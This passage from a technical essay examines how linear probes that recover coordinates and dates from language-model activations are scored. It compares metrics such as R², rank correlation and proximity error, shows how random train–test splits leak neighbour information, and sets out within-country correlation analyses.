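In the first row, the remote entity's true value is 100 and its prediction is 60. This error of 40 contributes 1,600 of the total squared error of 1,690, so it almost completely determines R². Correcting it raises R² to 0.99. Proximity error is 0 either way, because no other prediction is closer to 100.

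Swapping the first two predictions barely changes R² but doubles the median absolute error. The entity at 0 is now predicted at 9, and one other prediction, 4, is closer to 0, so its proximity error is 1/5. The entity at 10 is now predicted at 4, and the predictions 9 and 12 are both closer to 10, so its proximity error is 2/5. The other three proximity errors stay at 0, and the mean is 0.6/5 = 0.12.

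The last row shows most clearly the risk of relying on a single metric. Every prediction is 15 units too high, yet R² is better than the original probe's because 15 is small compared with the spread of the true values, and rank correlation is perfect. But this row has the worst proximity error and median error of the four, since a shift of 15 is enough to mix up neighbours that are 10 apart.

### Where the metrics disagree on real probes

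Barenholtz's conclusion that Wikipedia2Vec's fixed vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates holds for R² but not for median distance error. The fixed vectors had an R² of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, while Pythia's activations had 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude. The median error was 2,448 km for the fixed vectors, about twice the 1,192 km for Pythia.

Both sets of numbers can be right if the errors have different distributions. For Pythia to have half the median error but about the same squared error, it must have more very large misses. The pattern also appears in Barenholtz's comparison of Pythia with GloVe, another collection of fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. On a random split, R² is higher with Pythia than with GloVe, at 0.75 versus 0.48 for latitude and 0.79 versus 0.55 for longitude, so root-mean-square error is about a third lower. Median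 error is about 60% lower, at 5° versus 12° for latitude and 13° versus 34° for longitude.

A plausible explanation is that Pythia must identify each place from its name alone. When it identifies the right place, the prediction is fairly precise, but when it confuses two places with similar names, the prediction may be on another continent. The Wikipedia2Vec vectors already belong to the right article, so they avoid such confusions but give a less precise position. Barenholtz doesn't test this explanation. Pythia's activations also contain several times as many numbers as the 300 in each fixed vector, which may account for some of the extra precision.

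Fixed vectors match Pythia if a few misses of 10,000 km are considered as bad as many misses of 2,500 km, but Pythia's activations locate a typical place clearly more precisely. The metrics don't always conflict. On historical figures, the Wikipedia2Vec vectors beat Pythia on both, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.74 and a median error of 109 years against 124.

Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole type of artwork, such as books, out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on that type. With Llama-2-70B, the average proximity error for the omitted types rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but rank correlation stayed high. They suggest that the probe gets the offset wrong because books, films and songs are spread differently over the years. The last row of the five-point table shows such an error, a constant shift that leaves the order intact.

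#### Principal components

Their other comparison of metrics matters more to the argument about what the models represent. Principal components are directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the first *k* components alone and found that rank correlation rose much faster than R² as *k* increased.

They interpret the gap as further evidence that the model explicitly represents space and time. A property that appears in the first dozen components must account for much of the variation in the activations, and they think the probe needs the additional components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. They also observed that the first several components separate types of entity, which would explain why two or three are not enough.

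The first part of this argument is reasonable. If the model had a separate, unrelated direction for each of some 200 countries, a dozen components could not hold them all. But a few directions for continents or eras would fit easily, and rank correlation is high for any probe that puts these broad groups in the right order. When discussing held-out countries, Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of group features could explain their results.

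The gap between the two curves is much weaker evidence, because it would appear even if no conversion were needed. Suppose that predictions and true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and that the predictions have the ideal spread and no offset. Then R² is $r^2$, while Spearman's coefficient is

$$r_s = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)$$

which is always close to *r*. An R² of 0.25 goes with a rank correlation of 0.48, and an R² of 0.50 with one of 0.69. Rank correlation therefore runs ahead of R² whenever a probe gradually gains information. Plotting it against the square root of R² would remove most of this effect, and only a gap that remained would need explaining.

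It is also unclear why converting coordinates should take so many components. A linear probe with an intercept fits a scale and an offset even with one component, and converting a flat two-coordinate map into latitude and longitude takes four weights and two intercepts. More would be needed if the model's map were strongly curved. For a single coordinate, one can check this by passing the predictions of a probe with few components through an increasing curve fitted on the training data. The curve keeps the predictions in the same order, so if the wrong scale was the only problem, R² should rise to nearly its full value. If R² stays low, the later components are supplying information about where things are.

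R² and proximity error also differ in how they change with model size. R² on world places is 0.03 higher for Llama-2-70B than for Llama-2-7B, but the proximity error for ordinary test places, averaged over countries, is 0.071 for both. This average gives a country with ten test places as much weight as one with a thousand, whereas R² weights every place equally, so the larger model's gains may be concentrated in countries with many places.

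### Latitude and longitude on a round Earth

R² in degrees treats the world as a flat rectangle, cut along the 180° meridian in the Pacific. The cut inflates a few errors in scoring and also affects training, because the probe is trained on the same coordinates. When the activations fit several places, a probe that minimizes squared error predicts an average of their coordinates. If the activations fit Fiji, near 178° east, and Samoa, near 172° west, equally well, the predicted longitude is the average of 178 and −172, which is 3° east. At the islands' latitude, this is in the Atlantic off Angola, on the other side of the world from both.

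Longitude errors computed by subtraction can exceed 180°, the largest possible separation between two meridians. When Barenholtz left Oceania out of training, Pythia's median longitude error there was 181.0°. Replacing each difference Δ larger than 180° with 360° − Δ would correct this. The correct median can't be recovered from the published one, because more than half of the individual errors would change.

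The rectangle is also too wide near the poles. One degree of longitude covers about $111\cos\varphi$ kilometres at latitude $\varphi$, so an error of 10° is about 1,110 km at the equator and 380 km at 70° north. Both add the same amount to the squared error in degrees, so fitting the probe gives longitude errors in the far north too much weight for the distance they represent.

Scoring with great-circle distance solves the measurement problem, since the haversine formula gives the same result if 360° is added to a longitude. However, a linear probe can predict a latitude of 95° north, which the formula treats as a point 5° beyond the pole on the opposite side, so predicted latitudes should be limited to the range from −90° to 90° before scoring.

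To fix the training as well, the probe can predict a point in three dimensions instead of two angles:

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

The table of targets now has three columns, and ridge regression works as before. Places on either side of the 180° meridian have nearly equal targets, and a given distance on the ground counts equally everywhere. A prediction usually falls inside the globe, so the researcher divides it by its length to move it to the surface, converts it back into latitude and longitude, and computes the great-circle distance. The original length is also informative, because the average of two places lies just under the surface if they are neighbours and near the centre if they are on opposite sides of the world.

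In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained such a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using the 2023 world places. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. Straight-line distance is almost the same as surface distance for nearby points, but for opposite points it is 12,742 km instead of 20,015 km. The straight-line error also includes the predictions' depth unless they are first moved to the surface.

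The result shows that the method works, but not that it beats predicting latitude and longitude, because the post gives no distance error for that version. The result also isn't comparable with Barenholtz's median of 758 km for Llama-2-7B. Before training the probe, jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them. A probe would probably make its largest errors on those places, and a mean is especially sensitive to large errors.

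Three-dimensional targets are worth the small extra effort for any worldwide dataset. For the United States or New York City, the 180° meridian is irrelevant, and it's enough to multiply longitudes by the cosine of the area's average latitude before fitting, so that one unit is the same distance north–south and east–west.

### Choosing a metric

Most studies should report at least two of these metrics, because a probe can score well on any one of them and still fail in a way that another would reveal.

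| Question | Metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How close is a typical prediction? | Median distance in kilometres or years | Everything about the worse half of the errors, unless quartiles are added |
| How large are the errors when bad misses count in full? | Mean distance | Whether most predictions are good |
| How much better are the predicted values than an average? | R² | Local mix-ups in a sample with a wide range |
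| Are the entities in the right overall order? | Rank correlation | Wrong scale or offset, and disorder among neighbours |
| Is a prediction precise enough for how crowded its surroundings are? | Proximity error, with the pool stated | Large misses in sparsely covered areas |

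## How random splits let neighbouring entities leak information

A random split of the world places puts a training place close to almost every test place. If the roughly 31,700 training places were scattered at random over the world's land, the nearest one would be about 34 km away on average. Real places cluster, so the typical distance is shorter. A probe could therefore get below Llama-2-7B's median error of 758 km without anything like a map, if it could match each test place to the training places it resembles and output their location.

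The date datasets are even denser. The historical figures dataset includes up to 350 people per decade, so in a full decade about 28 people in the training set died in the same year as a given person in the test set. If four fifths of the headlines go into training, each test headline shares its publication date with five or six training headlines on average, and some of these presumably cover the same event.

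### How the probe uses the neighbours

Suppose the test set contains a town in Brittany. The training set contains hundreds of other French places, some of them Breton, and their activations share whatever directions the model uses to represent being French or Breton. Ridge regression weights these directions so that predictions for Breton places fall close to 48° north and 3° west, because this reduces the squared error for all of them at once. The test town's activations contain the same directions, so the probe predicts nearly the same coordinates for it.

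This only requires the activations to differ between Brittany and Alsace, not to record that Brittany lies west of Alsace. The probe learns where each region is from the training coordinates.

Tuning the ridge penalty by cross-validation doesn't prevent this leakage. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one town at a time and leaves its neighbours in the training set, so it favours a penalty weak enough for the probe to learn where each cluster lies. Choosing the layer on a random validation set has the same weakness. Adding more training places makes the problem worse, since each test place then has closer neighbours.

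### Country membership without geography

In the extreme case that Gurnee and Tegmark warned about, the activations record only which country a place is in. Suppose that every place in country *c* has the same activations, a vector $u_c$ of length one, and that the vectors of different countries are at right angles. Let $m_c$ be the average latitude of the country's training places. The probe can then use the weights

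$$w = \sum_c m_c u_c$$

For a place in country *c*, every term of the sum except the one for *c* is zero, so the prediction is $u_c \cdot w = m_c$. A second set of weights predicts longitude in the same way. Plotting the two predictions together gives a recognisable world map, even though the activations encode only which country each place is in.

The argument also holds without the right angles, which only simplify the arithmetic. If no country's vector is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights gives every country its correct latitude. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per name, so the vectors for 200 or so countries can easily meet this condition.

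#### Four countries

A small example shows how this affects R². Four countries with the same number of places have average latitudes of −30°, 0°, 30° and 60°. Within each country, latitude has a standard deviation of 5°, and the activations encode only the country.

Under a random split, the probe learns all four averages and its only error is the variation within countries, with a variance of 25. The overall mean is 15°, so the variance between countries is (45² + 15² + 15² + 45²)/4 = 1,125, and the total variance is 1,150. Therefore

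$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{25}{1150} = 0.98$$

If we leave out each country in turn, the omitted country's feature is absent from all the training places. Its weight therefore has no effect on the fit to the training data, and the ridge penalty keeps it at zero. The prediction for that country is then the intercept, which is the mean latitude of the other three countries.

| Omitted country's average latitude | Probe's answer | Average error |
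|---|---|---|
| −30° | 30° | 60° too far north |
| 0° | 20° | 20° too far north |
| 30° | 10° | 20° too far south |
| 60° | 0° | 60° too far south |

The squared average errors have a mean of (3,600 + 400 + 400 + 3,600)/4 = 2,000. Adding the variance within countries gives 2,025, so the pooled R² against the overall mean is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2025}{1150} = -0.76$$

Against the training mean, R² is exactly 0, because the probe's answer is the training mean.

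When R² is pooled over blocks, a probe that has learned nothing transferable always scores below zero on the usual formula, so −0.76 does not show that the probe is systematically wrong about new countries. Rank correlation is even more misleading here. Omitting a country moves the training mean away from that country's latitude, so the pooled predictions are in nearly the reverse order of the true latitudes, with a rank correlation of about −0.97.

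Suppose a second model's activations contain latitude itself, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5°. A probe on these activations scores about 0.98 under a random split, the same as the country-only probe. It still scores about 0.98 when each country is left out in turn, because the relationship between activation and latitude is the same everywhere. The random-split score therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, and a high score doesn't prove leakage either.

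Barenholtz found that nearly all the variance in real places' coordinates lies between countries, as in the example. But real activations are unlikely to be as simple as either model. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that language models use a hierarchical mesh, in which a place is represented as a combination of its nearest reference points at several scales, from large regions down to neighbourhoods. If that is right, a probe trained without French places has no weights for the French reference points and must rely on the coarser ones. It would do badly on French towns even though the model organises them spatially. Poor performance on a held-out country is therefore weaker evidence against a map than good performance is for one.

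### Clues in the names

Place names also leak information from the training set to the test set. Many names in the list share the first word of "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe trained on a few of them can roughly locate any other place whose name begins with "Iowa's".

Garg measured how well spelling alone predicts an entity's coordinates or date. He counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name, fitted several kinds of predictor to these counts on the released training entities, and kept the kind that did best on a validation set. The predictors use no language model, so all their geographical and historical information comes from the training coordinates and dates.

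| Dataset | R² from spelling (95% interval) | Share of remaining gap closed, Llama-2-7B | Share of remaining gap closed, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Artworks | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
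| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The last two columns give $(R^2 - s)/(1 - s)$, where *s* is the spelling score and $R^2$ is the probe's published score. This is the share of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score that the probe closes. Garg treats these shares as approximate because the true ceiling is probably below one, which would make the positive shares larger, and a better spelling predictor would make them smaller.

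For world places, spelling accounts for about two thirds of the published R², but the probes score well above the spelling predictor. For New York City, the 7B model's score of 0.22 is below the spelling predictor's, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the spelling predictor's interval, so either result could come from borough names and numbers in the strings rather than a map of the city. This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that the larger model's better score points towards detailed maps of individual cities, since a larger model might use the same clues better.

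The low score for artworks is the most relevant to the choice of split, because this dataset keeps everything by one creator on the same side. "Stephen King's" therefore can't appear in both training and test names, and whatever the predictor learns about the dates of King's books doesn't help it date anyone else's. Garg says only that this may explain the low score. He is right to be cautious, because the New York split is also grouped, by complex, and the spelling predictor still scores 0.33 there, plausibly, he thinks, because different complexes share borough names and numbers.

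A simpler possibility is that titles from 1950 to 2020 carry less information about their dates than the names of people who lived up to 3,000 years ago carry about theirs. Garg used the released splits throughout, so his results can't separate these explanations. Scoring the spelling predictor on a random split of the same artworks would help separate them. If R² rose from 0.16 to about 0.5, the grouping would be responsible for most of the difference.

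### Forests and cities

Ecologists have had the same problem with maps. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tried to predict forest biomass in central Africa. They combined inventories of 11.8 million trees into about 60,000 squares, each one kilometre wide. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it used nine satellite measurements and 27 climate and terrain variables.

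With ten random folds, R² was 0.53. Dividing the squares into 44 geographical clusters and leaving out one cluster at a time reduced it to 0.14. The root-mean-square error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 from always guessing the training mean.

They also tested 1,000 squares one at a time, removing all training squares within a chosen radius, to see how the score depended on distance. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only the squares' coordinates did about as well as the full model at every radius. The satellite and climate data therefore did little more than indicate which training squares were nearby.

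Ploton and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the coordinates of each square from its satellite, climate and terrain data, with a root-mean-square error of only about 25 km. This is effectively a regression probe for location, so it bears directly on language models. Each locality has a distinctive combination of values, and a flexible model can learn from the training squares where each combination occurs. The low error therefore isn't evidence that rainfall and leaf reflectance contain a map of Africa. A linear probe is less flexible than a random forest, but it can do much of the same when it has thousands of activations to combine.

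The size of the effect varies with how densely the data cover an area. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for numerical representations of urban areas, found that random splits gave higher scores than splits by spatial block for most tasks and models. The inflation was greatest for densely sampled targets such as population, and smaller for coarser ones such as GDP. Models that took coordinates as input gained a lot from random splits on the dense targets. This suggests that random splits inflate probe scores most where the entities are packed most closely, as in the New York and headline datasets.

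### Brain scans

Neuroscientists often use a language model's activations to predict brain recordings of people reading or hearing the same text. The regression runs in the opposite direction from a probe, but the split matters in the same way, because recordings made a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading or hearing.

Feghhi and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of features that contain no language. In their main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Each passage had its own set of feature columns, unrelated to those of any other passage, and neighbouring sentences within a passage had similar values. These features correspond to the country-only activations, with passages instead of countries.

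Earlier studies had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so most test sentences had a neighbour from the same passage in training. Under this shuffled split, the language-free features predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did in both of the dataset's experiments. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second. Such features can't help when whole passages are left out, because the columns for a test passage are zero throughout training.

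The split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL predicted the scans best. With shuffled sentences, the early and late layers did best and the middle layers worst, while with whole passages left out, the middle layers did best. The correlation between the layers' scores under the two splits was −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. This is more serious than leakage raising every score equally, which would leave comparisons between layers valid, because a random split would have led researchers to the wrong layers.

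Other recordings gave different results. With electrodes on the surface of the brain, which are less affected by slow drift, the layers' scores under the two splits correlated positively, at 0.62, although the language-free features still did 92% as well as GPT2-XL. In a third dataset, recorded in a scanner while people listened to stories, the language-free features had an R² about 104 times as large as GPT2-XL's under the shuffled split. When whole stories were held out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

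Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, a software library for this kind of study, found the same pattern in two further datasets of people listening to stories. Shuffled folds gave substantially higher scores than folds made of continuous stretches of time, and trimming the edges of those stretches lowered the scores a little more. The library includes a language-free baseline that researchers can run on their own data. It starts from a table of similarities between time points *i* and *j*,

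$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|i-j|}{\ell}\right)$$

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with time. A singular value decomposition then turns the table into a short list of features for each time point, so that two points have similar features if they are close in time, regardless of what the person heard.

This baseline is also a useful control for probes, but only when the target is something other than location or date that varies smoothly over space or time, such as a city's population or a quantity that changes along a text. If the target is a latitude or date, features built from it already contain the answer.

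#### A case with little leakage

Random splits don't always inflate scores by much. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six recent open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by artificial random processes. Each process switches between a few hidden states, and the current state determines how likely each letter is. The probes predicted the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. These probabilities change slowly, so consecutive positions have similar values.

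The main analysis trained each probe on 1,000 random positions from the last 5,000 and tested it on the other 4,000. The appendix repeats the analysis with training positions from one continuous stretch, and again with test positions from a different sequence. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² at the best layer was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the continuous stretch and 0.976 with the new sequence, so leakage can explain very little of the score here.

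One family of processes, called Arch, was an exception. For its slowest-changing member, the probe on Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 with the random split, 0.64 with the continuous stretch and 0.74 with the new sequence. For the fastest-changing member, the scores were 0.94, 0.92 and 0.92. Leakage may explain the slowest process's higher score with the random split, where the nearest training position is on average fewer than three letters away. Calculated from the processes' definitions, the influence of the current state takes about 53 letters to fall by half in the slowest process, compared with about five in the fastest.

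But Balcells and colleagues suggest another reason for the drop in score, which they haven't tested. A continuous stretch of a slow process covers only part of the range of possible probabilities, so the probe may not see enough variety in training. Any split that removes neighbours also tends to remove variety, so the drop is only an upper limit on the effect of leakage.

### Measuring autocorrelation with Moran's I

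Moran's I measures how similar neighbouring entities are. For a quantity $x_i$, such as the value of one activation for place *i*, it is

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and no place is its own neighbour. The researcher chooses what counts as a neighbour, such as places within 50 km of each other or people who died within five years of each other. If neighbours tend to be on the same side of the mean, $I$ is positive. If position makes no difference, the expected value of $I$ is $-1/(n-1)$, which is close to zero for thousands of places.

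Suppose six towns lie along a road and only adjacent towns count as neighbours. An activation that is 1 in the first three towns and 0 in the last three, as a feature for country membership might be, has a Moran's I of 0.6. If the values alternate between 1 and 0, Moran's I is −1.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, applied this to Mistral-7B-Instruct and about 20,000 places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four states in the north-eastern United States. They examined 12,288 activations from three layers, and 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant I of at least 0.3. Part of this autocorrelation comes from the prompts, because each one named the place's country, province or state, and they averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Places in Wales would have similar activations simply because every prompt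 for them contained "Wales". But one activation rose gradually from the north of Italy to the south, although the prompts mentioned only provinces.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to separate activations into more interpretable features. One feature was high across southern Italy and low everywhere else. This is the kind of regional membership feature that Gurnee and Tegmark worried about, at a scale that doesn't match any country or province. More than 99% of the 32,768 features were zero for every place. Of the 150 or so that were active for at least one place, 67 (over two fifths) had an I of at least 0.3.

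To check a probing dataset for possible leakage, a researcher can combine Moran's I with the distances between training and test entities:

1. Calculate I for the activations, or for their first few principal components, in successive distance bands. For the band from 50 to 100 km, for instance, only pairs that far apart get a weight of 1.
2. Find the distance at which I falls to about zero. This is the range of the autocorrelation.
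3. For each test entity, find the distance to the nearest training entity, and compare these distances with the range.

If most test entities have a training entity well within the range of autocorrelation, the split tests prediction between similar neighbours. Ploton and colleagues measured this range with a variogram, a curve of how different two values are at each distance. Biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km and the predictors up to 250–500 km, while the squares in their sample were often adjacent.

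Splitting by blocks can still leave test locations close to training locations, so the distances are worth checking. Chu and colleagues divided Los Angeles into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and held out a random fifth of them. Each cell measures about 555 by 527 metres, so every test location is within about 264 metres of the nearest edge of its cell, and the cell across that edge is usually a training cell. They made their London cells about twice as wide to create larger gaps.

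Calculating Moran's I for the probe's errors can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Autocorrelated errors are a standard warning sign in spatial statistics, and they can occur in a probe that predicts coordinates. The country-only probe, for example, puts all the northern towns of a country too far south, so neighbouring towns have similar errors. But Ploton and colleagues found no autocorrelation in the errors from their random folds, because the model had absorbed the spatial structure into its predictions, even though it was useless 100 km from its training data.

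Moran's I does not distinguish activations that encode coordinates from those that encode only membership in a group such as a country, because both make neighbours similar. Comparing pairs of places the same distance apart, some in the same country and some on opposite sides of a border, can help separate the two. If similarity drops sharply at the border and otherwise hardly depends on distance, the activations mostly encode country.

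### When using neighbours is legitimate

Nearby training entities count as leakage only if the evaluation is meant to measure accuracy without them. If someone wants to fill in missing coordinates in a database of towns, and towns with known coordinates surround each gap, the probe will have those neighbours in use, so a test should include them to estimate its accuracy correctly. Predicting between known points in this way is called interpolation. *Implicit neural representations as a coordinate-based framework for continuous environmental field reconstruction* (2026) interprets its random-split scores on species observations as measuring interpolation within the sampled areas, and its block scores as a more conservative guide to performance elsewhere.

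The forest maps failed because their random folds tested the model on squares next to training squares, although the model was meant to fill in large areas without any inventories. Spatial statisticians disagree about whether block holdouts make the opposite mistake by testing at greater distances than the model's use requires.

Training a language model probe on French towns is acceptable if the claim is only that the probe can locate new places in familiar regions. But if the claim is that the model itself places France between Spain and Germany, any French coordinates in the training data provide the answer. Published conclusions about world maps are usually closer to the second, stronger claim.

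Some overlaps between training and test data are hard to justify for either claim. Two buildings on one university campus, or two songs with the same artist's name in front, are almost the same entity. If a probe trained on one predicts the other correctly, this is evidence of little more than name recognition.

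## Scoring order within countries and centuries

A random split puts French towns in both the training and test sets, but its results can still help separate knowledge of countries from knowledge of positions inside them. A researcher can measure the two separately, without fitting another probe, using the test predictions, the true values and a country label for each place.

### The share of variance between groups

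Let $y_{gi}$ be the true value for entity *i* in group *g*, $\bar{y}_g$ the mean of that group's $n_g$ entities, and $\bar{y}$ the overall mean. The total squared deviation splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\sum_{g,i}(y_{gi}-\bar{y})^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2 + \sum_{g,i}(y_{gi}-\bar{y}_g)^2$$

The share of variance between groups, η², is the first term on the right divided by the total. On the 2023 test sets, Barenholtz found an η² between countries of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, η² between centuries was 0.996.

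The group-mean predictor turns this share into a score. It receives each test entity's true group and answers with the mean $m_g$ of that group's training entities, so its score is

$$R^2_{\text{group}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{g,i}(y_{gi}-m_g)^2}{\sum_{g,i}(y_{gi}-\bar{y})^2}$$

With many training entities per group, $m_g$ is close to $\bar{y}_g$ and the score is close to η². In Barenholtz's analysis, the predictor's R² was 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 1.00 (rounded) for year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78.

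The probe's lower scores don't mean that it is poor, because the group-mean predictor is given information that the probe has to extract from the activations. For dates, the comparison is close to circular, since the century label is derived from the year of death. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is 29 years, compared with roughly 450 for the whole dataset. A predictor that is given the century therefore leaves only about 0.4% of the variance unexplained.

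The comparison is more useful for places. It shows that order within countries can account for at most 0.03 or 0.04 of R², so a probe could score 0.88 whether it orders places within countries very well or not at all.

Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This erases all order within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. Squared error, like variance, splits into a part between countries and a part within them, which helps to explain the rise. For latitude, the error after the replacement is 0.07 of the total variance. True variation within countries accounts for 0.04 of this, and misplaced country averages account for about 0.03. The original error was 0.12, so errors within countries contributed about 0.09, compared with the 0.04 that would result from giving every place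 in a country the same latitude.

The probe's predictions are therefore too scattered within countries, and some of that scatter must come from misidentified places. If the probe puts a French town in Canada, the replacement moves it back to the middle of France, which improves R² whether or not the probe ordered the other French towns well.

### Correlation within groups

To measure local order directly, subtract each group's mean from the true values and from the predictions, then correlate what is left:

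$$r_w = \frac{\sum_{g,i}(y_{gi}-\bar{y}_g)(\hat{y}_{gi}-\bar{\hat{y}}_g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,i}(y_{gi}-\bar{y}_g)^2\;\sum_{g,i}(\hat{y}_{gi}-\bar{\hat{y}}_g)^2}}$$

Shifting all of a country's predictions by the same amount does not change this within-group correlation. A predictor that uses only the country gives every place in it the same value, so its predictions have no order within the country and the correlation is counted as zero.

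Psychologists use the same statistic when each participant supplies several pairs of measurements. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes it as fitting parallel lines, with one slope for everyone and a separate intercept for each participant. In the paper's invented example of ten participants with five measurements each, the correlation is 0.96 within participants but only 0.13 between the participants' averages. The two correlations can also have opposite signs, which is known as Simpson's paradox. So a probe can place countries very accurately and still reverse north and south within every one of them.

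Within countries, Llama-2-7B's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For historical figures, its correlation was 0.12 within centuries and 0.02 within decades. On the figures that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector, those fixed vectors scored 0.14 within centuries, about the same as Llama-2-7B's 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage over fixed vectors comes mostly from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century.

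Groups have to be at least as fine as the categories that the researcher wants to rule out. Within continents, Llama-2-7B's correlation was 0.80 for latitude and 0.50 for longitude, but the predictor given only each place's country reached 0.92 and 0.82 on the same measure. Llama-2-7B's within-continent correlations are therefore not good evidence of a map.

Countries with a large internal spread dominate $r_w$, because its sums use squared distances in degrees. A place in a country with a latitude standard deviation of 10° counts, on average, about eleven times as much as one in a country where it is 3°. A few very large errors can also lower $r_w$ sharply, even when most predictions are good. Suppose that places in a country have a standard deviation of 3°, and the probe predicts 95% of them perfectly but scatters the other 5% at random around the country's centre with a standard deviation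 of 25°. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.45, whereas a rank correlation within the country would still be about 0.9. Reporting the median of the within-country rank correlations alongside $r_w$ addresses both problems, provided that each country has enough test places.

### Narrow groups and low correlations

A narrow range lowers correlations as well as R², so a low within-group correlation can result from the narrowness of the groups alone. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The study's researchers found weaker correlations within bands of body mass index and concluded that the relation was weak or missing in the middle bands. Bland and Altman divided a different sample, with an overall correlation of 0.82, into bands. The correlation was lower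 in every band, although the line relating the two measurements stays the same across the bands, apart from chance.

The size of this effect on a probe is easy to estimate. Assume that predictions follow the true values in the same way everywhere, with equally large random errors in every group, and that the probe has the ideal spread for its accuracy. The slope of predictions on true values is then R², and the random part of the predictions has a variance of $R^2(1-R^2)$ as a share of the total variance. Cutting the range to the within-group share, 1 − η², gives

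$$r_w = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\eta^2)R^2}{(1-\eta^2)R^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

This is the correlation to expect if group boundaries have no special importance for the probe. The table compares it with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Activations or vectors | Latitude within countries: measured (expected) | Longitude within countries: measured (expected) | Death year within centuries: measured (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
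| GloVe | 0.06 (0.19) | 0.05 (0.18) | 0.05 (0.06) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 (0.34) | 0.12 (0.32) | 0.10 (0.10) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 (0.48) | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.12 (0.12) |

The narrow range of death years within a century explains nearly all of the result. A probe that is typically wrong by a century or more can't put people from the same century in order, even if it tracks time smoothly. The figure of 0.12 therefore adds almost nothing to the R² of 0.78, and it is poor evidence that Llama-2-7B encodes only which century people belong to. It isn't evidence for a timeline either, because gradual changes in vocabulary across generations would produce the same pattern, and the GloVe vectors fit the formula nearly as well.

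For places, all the measured correlations are below the expected ones. National borders seem to matter, in that the probes place countries better than they arrange the places inside them. This makes sense because a country has its own institutions and often its own language, while a century boundary such as 1800 is arbitrary. The formula is only a rough guide because its inputs are rounded and real errors vary in size.

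The slope of predictions on true values within groups is a useful addition because, unlike a correlation, it doesn't automatically shrink with the range. If *k* is the standard deviation of the predictions within groups divided by that of the true values, the slope is $r_wk$, and the squared error within groups divided by the true variance within groups is $1 - 2r_wk + k^2$. For latitude, the error calculated earlier makes this ratio 0.09/0.04 = 2.25, so *k* is about 1.5 and the slope about 0.5. The same calculation gives slopes of about 0.4 for longitude and 0.8 for death years. If groups made no difference, the slopes would be about 0.88 for latitude, 0.88 for longitude and 0.78 for death years. Barenholtz doesn't report slopes, but anyone with the predictions can compute them exactly.

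Bland and Altman see no point in looking within categories when the relation is clear in the whole sample. That advice suits waist measurements and body mass index better than probes, because body mass index is a continuous quantity, not four unrelated categories. A probe's activations could plausibly encode only which country a place is in, without any map of locations, and this would also produce a clear relation worldwide.

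### Refitting without country information

The correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 measure the order in one probe's predictions. They can understate the order available in the activations, because ridge regression fitted the probe's weights to reduce worldwide error.

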